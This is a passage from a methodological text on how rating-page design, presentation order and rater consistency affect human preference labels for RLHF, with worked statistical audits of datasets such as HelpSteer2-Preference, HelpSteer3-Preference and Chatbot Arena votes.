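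The results on wording are weak evidence, however, because each group had only 9 or 10 people, who judged 50 pairs each, and the significance tests compared individual labels rather than people. With 9 raters per group and a correlation of 0.05, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect would be about 17 points, or somewhat less with matched pairs. The experiment that displayed the figures had around 40 people per group, so its result is more reliable.

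Labels that fit the formula better didn't always produce a better reward function, the rule for awarding points that the algorithm infers from the choices. Training people to count points made their choices fit the points formula better, but the algorithm learned less from those choices than from the untrained group's. A team that compared only the labels would have missed this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the problem to the formula, which can leave several reward functions equally plausible.

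### Why layout and scale have no neutral point

Averaging works for presentation order because the two orders are mirror images, so nobody has to decide which one is correct.

Swapping the responses doesn't turn a slider into a pair of buttons, or a narrow column into a wide one. These features can favor a kind of text wherever it appears. Suppose version v of a page adds λ_v to a response's log-odds for every 100 words by which it is longer than its rival. If a is 100ℓ words longer than b, then

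P(a wins on version v) = σ(d + λ_v ℓ)

where d is the difference in scores without this bonus. A split-rater experiment can measure how much λ differs between two versions, but it can't measure λ for either one. Adding 0.1 to both values and subtracting 0.1ℓ from d would leave every prediction unchanged. If the versions differ by 0.2, the values could be 0.3 and 0.1, so that both pages favor long responses, or 0.1 and −0.1, so that one favors them and the other penalizes them. This ambiguity doesn't arise with presentation order, because the symmetry requires the two effects to be β and −β.

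Averaging over the versions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a detailed response beats a concise one 56% of the time on a side-by-side page and 46% of the time on a stacked page. The average is 51%, so the detailed response wins. If the team adds a second stacked design, also with a 46% win rate, the average falls to 49.3% and the concise response wins, even though no rater has changed their mind. The result depends on which designs the team includes and how much weight each gets.

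Some interface features can be swapped between the two responses. For example, either response can be assigned to the left end of a scale or to the key that accepts a code suggestion. A team can randomize these assignments and average over them, as it does with presentation order.

### Preferences that form during the task

If two pages produce different winners, the raters may have formed their preferences while answering, rather than arriving with preferences that one page distorted. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that people often form preferences this way. The evidence includes preference reversals, in which two supposedly equivalent methods of asking put the same options in a different order. Standard theories of rational choice assume that this doesn't happen, and Slovic asks how we can define a preference if different procedures give different orderings.

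*Utility invariance despite labile preferences* (Mellers, Weber and colleagues, 1995) argues that people's underlying values can stay the same even when the task changes how they combine them. The attribute a person considers more important affects choices more than ratings. For example, a rater who cares most about accuracy might choose the precise Rayleigh response but rate a friendlier, vaguer one higher. If this is right, a suitable statistical model could recover the stable values from both tasks. A project that needs a single winner would still have to decide whether to weigh those values as people do when choosing or when rating.

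Raters sometimes have no view, although both accounts assume that they do. Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a spectrum from settled preferences, through preferences that people construct on the spot, to answers with no opinion behind them, which survey researchers call non-attitudes. They looked for people who had scored very similar material at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 20% of 683 cases in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, and in 36% of 673 cases in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges, judging 57% to be non-attitudes and 32% to be constructed preferences. These percentages cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes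 are among all ratings.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues present the 13 points in their abstract as the effect of filtering, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

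Consistent raters don't necessarily have better judgment. Someone who rates every dangerous prompt 100 will look perfectly consistent, so filtering raters by consistency may favor people who use the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater can also be consistent while misunderstanding the question, such as by always reading "helpful" as "informative". They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Because they didn't compare versions of the rating page, their results show that some answers are unstable but not how much of that instability the interface causes.

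#### What choice blindness does not show

Wu tested whether people would notice a false record of their choice, and 50 people overlooked 91% of 200 swapped choices. This result doesn't show that preferences are mostly invented, because Wu didn't test whether people would make the same choice again.

Raters who missed the swap may still have had good reasons for their original choice. The page showed only one response, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", so a rater could have rejected the vague explanation of the blue sky, forgotten its exact wording a moment later, and trusted the heading. Some of the written reasons support this reading. In 69 of the 200 trials, they matched the response the person had chosen, not the one on the screen. In 42 trials they matched the response on the screen, and in 71 they were too general to match to either response. People explicitly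 noticed the swap in the other 18.

The 91% figure also isn't an error rate for preference labels, because ordinary projects don't swap people's answers. Wu's other experiment deliberately reversed labels to measure how such errors would affect a reward model, not how often they occur. Wu's participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which is more worrying, although errors in the original labels may explain some of the disagreement.

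Asking people to judge the same pair again is a more direct test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to their own questions, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of them. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", although the sample is so small that this gap could be due to chance. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. People answering at random would have repeated their choice at most half the time, so these choices were probably not arbitrary, though many were not settled.

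### Deciding which labels to use

If a split-rater experiment shows that raters prefer detailed responses on one page and concise ones on another, the team still has to choose which labels to train on. It could match the page to how people will use the model, choose the version with the most reliable answers or the one that encourages careful judgment, or report the results separately.

Matching the rating interface to the intended use makes sense when that use is known. If people will read the responses on a phone, raters should too, so that narrow columns affect both groups in the same way. But users rarely see two responses at once, and the same model may serve a phone app, a code editor and a company's internal software. And a response that pleases someone on a quick reading may still be bad advice.

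Reliable labels contain less noise, so a project needs fewer of them. To measure reliability, the team can ask some raters on each version to repeat a few pairs several days later. The team should reverse the order of the responses the second time, or people who always click on the left one will look perfectly reliable. Even then, a version can make raters more consistent by encouraging a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer response. Reliability is therefore best used to choose between versions that seem equally valid.

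Careful judgment matters most when mistakes are hard to spot, as in medical or legal answers. Wu suggests asking raters for explicit criteria before they choose, and the DxHF interface encourages closer reading by dividing responses into separate claims. But people can explain a factual error more easily than a bad tone, so they may give too much weight to what they can put into words. Demanding procedures can also tire raters. The team could show raters two of their own conflicting judgments and ask which one they stand by, though the interface used to ask could also affect their choice.

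A team that only needs a ranking can report results for each version of the interface instead of choosing one. If a beats b in every version tested, the choice among them doesn't matter for that comparison. If the winner varies, win rates of 56% and 46% are more informative than an average of 51%, though an untested version could fall outside that range. A reward model, however, has to give each response one score. A developer can train it with the version as an extra input, but then has to choose a version when scoring new responses.

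A survey researcher would first decide what the answers are supposed to measure. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that collecting preferences for RLHF is partly survey research, and that current practice falls short of the field's standards on this point. Coyne (2026) offers a way to decide what to measure in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, based on the role raters play.

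If raters are standing in for the designers, the right label is the one the designers would give. The designers can label a few hundred pairs themselves, and the team can choose the version whose raters agree with those labels most often. If raters are providing evidence about facts, the team should choose the version whose raters are most often correct on questions with known answers. For instance, a physicist could check the two explanations of the blue sky.

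If raters represent the public, high agreement is no longer a sign of success, because people may really want different things. The team then needs a representative group of raters, and the question should make clear what the votes will decide. Coyne gives the example "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?"

Coyne recommends separating the dimensions of a judgment, since raters can play a different role in each. For accuracy, a team could choose a rating page by testing its ratings against known answers. For tone, which has no such test, the team could use the page closest to the finished product and also publish the results from the other versions.

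## Auditing a preference dataset after collection

An auditor who receives a finished preference dataset can't randomize the presentation order again, and has only the file and whatever its makers wrote about it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists measuring a user interface's effect on the data as an open question. But an auditor can often measure the effect of presentation order if the file shows which response was in which slot.

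### Recovering the slots

A file that contains only "chosen" and "rejected" has lost the presentation order, so the auditor should look for an earlier version. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, stores its texts as "response1" and "response2". NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025) discards those names before training. It copies Response 1 into "chosen" if the grade is negative and Response 2 if the grade is positive. If the grade is zero, it copies Response 1 into both fields and drops Response 2. An auditor who finds records with identical "chosen" and "rejected" texts should suspect such a conversion.

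Names such as A and B aren't proof of the order on the screen, because someone may have assigned them after the vote, as Wedgwood and colleagues did. Raters' written comments can help establish the order. NVIDIA's public description of its dataset, *HelpSteer 3* (2025), includes two sample comparisons, each with comments from three raters. In both, all three raters use "@Response 1" for the text that the file calls "response1". Unless software rewrote the comments, these raters saw the same numbering. If that was true throughout the dataset, averaging the three grades for each comparison can't cancel a position effect, because all three contain it.

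Next, the auditor needs to establish how the software chose the order. If neither the documentation nor the code explains this, the auditor can check whether the data are consistent with a coin flip for each comparison. With coin flips, each model should be in slot 1 about half the time. For a model with 1,000 comparisons, the count should fall between 469 and 531 in 95% of cases.

Equal counts are not enough, though, because a script could put a model first on every coding prompt and second on every other prompt, and the totals might still match. The auditor should also compare the slots on anything that existed before the vote, such as the topic of the prompt and the length of the response. This comparison works even without model names. Response lengths in HelpSteer2-Preference have a standard deviation of 1,063 characters, so with 9,125 pairs, an average difference of 50 characters between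 the slots would be about three standard errors.

### Counting votes within pairs, raters and periods

If one slot gets more votes overall, the auditor should repeat the count within each pair of models. This requires a dataset that names the models, such as LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations*, which contains 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from April to June 2023. Each record also includes the vote, an anonymized user ID and a timestamp. The responses came from 20 models (LMSYS, 2023), which makes 190 possible pairs with an average of about 174 votes each. That is too few to say much about any one pair, so the auditor has to combine the estimates across pairs.

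Votes that compare a model with itself are especially useful for detecting presentation effects. Neither side can have the stronger model, so a lopsided result suggests that presentation affected the votes, even if nobody randomized the order. One set of arena votes on Hugging Face contains such comparisons. The preview shows three between GPT-3.5 Turbo and itself, with one tie and two votes for the response on the right, but that is far too few to establish an effect.

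Counting votes by rater can reveal side preferences that cancel out in the total. If each rater cast 60 votes and nobody favored a side, the raters' shares for slot 1 would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points by chance alone. An observed standard deviation of 12 points would mean that the raters' underlying rates of choosing slot 1 also vary, with a standard deviation of about 10 points (√(12² − 6.5²)). Chatbot Arena's early data allow only a rough version of this check because the average visitor voted two or three times.

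Counting by period can reveal a change in the page, such as LMArena's switch to a new interface in 2025. Changes to the instructions matter too. While helpfulness ratings were being collected for *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA and the company supplying the raters clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases. This and other improvements raised agreement on helpfulness from a weighted kappa of 0.465 to 0.706. An auditor needs dates to separate the early ratings from the later ones.

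The scale in the file may also differ from the one raters used. NVIDIA's description of HelpSteer3 defines a grade of 0 as "about the same", but raters had no such option, and the zeros come from averaging. The same grade can also mean different things in related datasets. The HelpSteer3-Preference instructions tied each grade to the difference between the two helpfulness ratings: up to one point for "slightly better", one or two for "better", and two or more for "much better". The published HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines had no such rule.

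Someone may also recode the scale after release. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and "both bad" as 0. Suppose these scores belong to the first model listed, and that each model wins 35% of votes, with 15% ties and 15% "both bad". The first model's average would be 0.425, which looks like a bias against the first position but comes entirely from scoring "both bad" as 0.

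### HelpSteer2-Preference

Response 2 won 41.6% of the 9,125 tasks in HelpSteer2-Preference, and Response 1 won 36.5%. If neither slot had an advantage, each of the roughly 7,130 tasks with a winner would be like a coin flip, and the difference between the two totals would have a standard deviation of √7,130, or about 84 tasks. The actual difference is about 465 tasks, or 5.5 standard deviations, which is too large to attribute to chance.

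Wang and colleagues call the gap a position bias whether it came from stronger models in slot 2 or from raters favoring what they read last, but only the second explanation is a position effect. If they had known that the order was random, they could have ruled out the first. In their later conference slides, they mention only the second explanation and give no new evidence for it.

Slightly uneven placement of the models could produce the whole gap, for example if a few batches listed the newest models last. The responses came from three generations of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, from Mixtral and from human writers, and the two responses in a pair always came from different sources. Suppose the stronger source wins 65% of the time regardless of order. If a script always put it second in 22% of tasks and shuffled the rest, Response 2 would win 50% + 0.22 × 15% = 53.3% of the time, which matches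 its actual share of the tasks with a winner.

The helpfulness ratings seem to support this explanation. Response 2 had the higher rating in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, a similar gap. A stronger response should get a higher rating wherever it appears. However, each rater scored both responses in turn, so a rater who was more impressed by the last one could have rated it higher. Ratings from people who each saw only one response would be better evidence.

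The strength of the preferences points the other way. The last three columns below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Preference | For Response 2 | For Response 1 | Response 2's share | Log-odds | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 18.5% | 14.8% | 55.6% | 0.22 | 6.1 |
| Better or much better | 23.1% | 21.7% | 51.6% | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| All | 41.6% | 36.5% | 53.3% | 0.13 | 5.5 |

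Most of the gap comes from slight preferences. If the gap arose because stronger models were often in slot 2, it should usually be at least as large among clear wins. It looks more like raters broke near-ties in favor of the second response.

Length could also explain many of the slight preferences for Response 2, because the guidelines tell raters to break ties by length and the texts in slot 2 may have been shorter on average. Anyone with the file can check this by comparing lengths within each grade. They can also look only at pairs with equal helpfulness ratings and similar lengths. If Response 2 still wins more often there, a position effect becomes more likely.

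The gap was present before Wang and colleagues averaged the grades. Among 24,698 written justifications from individual raters, 52.9% favored Response 2. The evidence slightly favors a real position effect, but uneven placement could still explain much or all of the gap.

### HelpSteer3-Preference

HelpSteer3-Preference has a much clearer asymmetry than its overall average shows. Negative grades favor Response 1 and positive grades favor Response 2. The standard errors below are calculated from the published standard deviations.

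| Subset | Tasks | Mean grade | Standard error | Distance from zero in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 2.0 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.8 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 0.020 | 6.3 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.042 | 0.019 | 2.2 |
| All | 40,476 | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.3 |

An auditor who looked only at the bottom row would miss that the code subset clearly leans towards Response 1 and the other three subsets lean slightly towards Response 2. Together, those three have a mean of 0.032, about 2.9 standard errors above zero.

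Scale AI supplied the raters for the general and science subsets as well as for code, so the vendor can't explain the difference by itself. The code raters had different backgrounds, however, because the project required software engineering experience. They also read the longest responses, averaging 2,101 characters, so some may have stopped reading once they found a working answer in slot 1, as many Copilot Arena users seem to have done. Alternatively, the models may have been placed unevenly. The 17 models included some built for code, such as Codestral, and a script may have listed these before the others.

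An auditor can test only some of these explanations with the published fields. Each record has the type of task, the language, the conversation, both responses, and up to three grades with comments, but no model names, rater IDs or dates. An auditor can still check whether the lean appears in every programming language. Python accounts for 38% of the code tasks, or about 3,400, so a mean of −0.128 there would be nearly four standard errors from zero. A lean confined to one or two languages would suggest a problem with particular batches.

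#### When a small effect is not chance

Wang and colleagues describe the asymmetries in HelpSteer3-Preference as "low position bias" because each mean is small relative to its standard deviation. For code, the ratio is 0.128 / 1.923, or about 0.07. This ratio is a reasonable measure of the effect's size, but it can't be used to tell whether the effect is real. As the number of tasks grows, the standard error shrinks while the standard deviation stays about the same. With 8,857 tasks, a mean can be small relative to the standard deviation and still be far too large to be due to chance.

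Whether a small effect matters depends on how the data is used. A mean of −0.128 would result if 3.2% of the tasks in a balanced dataset changed from "Response 2 is better" to "Response 1 is better". If the order was random, those changes are spread over all kinds of responses. Judging from Wu's experiments with reversed labels, they should then lower a reward model's accuracy by well under a point.

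If the order wasn't random, the same small effect can systematically favor one model. With an advantage of 0.13 log-odds, the size of the gap in HelpSteer2-Preference, a model always shown in the better slot would get 53.3% of the votes against an equally good rival.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares its gap of 5.1 points among human annotators with position biases of 25% to 75% in AI judges, but the two were measured differently. The AI figures come from tests that showed judges each pair in both orders and counted how often they chose the same slot both times. The human figure is only the difference between two totals, in which opposite preferences cancel out.

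### What to do if the order was not random

If the dataset includes model names, the auditor can compare the same two models in both orders. Suppose model b was in slot 2 in 900 comparisons with model a, winning 58% of them, and in slot 1 in only 100, winning 54%. Slot 2 then has 56.8% of all the votes, 13.6 percentage points more than slot 1. The estimated position effect is only 4 points, the difference between b's win rates in the two slots. The rest of the gap arises because b is the better model and usually appeared second. The 4-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 5 points, because b was in slot 1 in only 100 comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model with an order term can estimate the position effect using all the model pairs together.

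Comparing within pairs removes differences in the models' overall strength, but not every confounder. If b came first mainly on easy prompts, for example, the two orders would also differ in prompt difficulty. Adjusting for the type of prompt can help, as long as both orders occurred for each type.

Without model names, the auditor can estimate a plausible range. Attributing the whole gap in HelpSteer2-Preference to position gives ln(41.6 / 36.5), or about 0.13 log-odds. This indicates the scale of the effect but isn't an upper limit. The calculation treats every pair as evenly matched, and if the scores typically differed by 1, it would take a position effect of about 0.17 to produce the same gap. Stronger models may also have appeared in slot 1 more often, which would have masked part of a larger effect.

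To allow for uneven placement, the auditor has to assume a limit on how uneven it was. Suppose the stronger source wins 65% of the time and was fixed in one slot for at most 20% of tasks, with placement shuffled in the rest. Uneven placement could then have moved Response 2's share by up to 3 points in either direction. That leaves between 0.3 and 6.3 points for position, or roughly 0.01 to 0.25 log-odds for evenly matched pairs. The range is wide, but all of it is far below Copilot Arena's 1.8 log-odds. An auditor who thinks 20% is too low can repeat the calculation with a higher figure.

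Collecting new labels is the most informative option. The auditor draws a random sample of pairs and has two new raters judge each pair, one in each order. The individual justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference imply a position effect of at most 5.8 points, assuming uneven placement hid none of it. If about 30% of the sampled pairs get different verdicts in the two orders, detecting an effect of that size 80% of the time takes about 700 pairs (under 8% of the dataset), or 1,400 judgments.

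The new labels can also show whether the texts originally in slot 2 were better, since those texts would then win more often across both orders. This test needs a larger sample because those texts would be expected to win only about 53% of comparisons. The new rating page should match the original as closely as possible. Even then, the original raters may have had a position effect that the new raters don't show, especially if the original raters worked faster or had different instructions.

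### What the documentation should state

Public datasets vary widely in how much of this audit they allow. The table covers three of the datasets above and is based on their fields and descriptions.

| Dataset | Model behind each response | Rater ID | Date of each vote | How the order was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | No | No | No | Not stated |
| Chatbot Arena conversations, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
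| Left and right votes on Hugging Face | Yes | No | Yes | No documentation |

None of the three explains how the order was chosen, although one sentence would be enough. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a study in which 100 people compared AI-written answers with real forum posts, describes most of the interface in one short passage. The two answers appeared side by side, in an order randomized for each item, and raters didn't know which one came from an AI. Below them on the same page were two questions. The paper gives the full wording of both and includes a figure showing the page. The main ambiguity is whether everyone who judged an item saw its two answers in the same order.

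A dataset's documentation should state:

- whether the names in the file, such as "Response 1", match the slots raters saw
- how the software chose the order, and whether it did so once per pair or again for each rater
- which model wrote each response, or at least how often each model was in each slot
- the layout, the exact wording of the question and scale, and the dates of any changes, preferably with a screenshot
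- whether the file includes anonymous rater IDs and times
- which labels the makers removed, averaged or recoded, and each slot's share of the votes before and after

If the makers can't publish model names, they can run the comparison within model pairs themselves and report the result.
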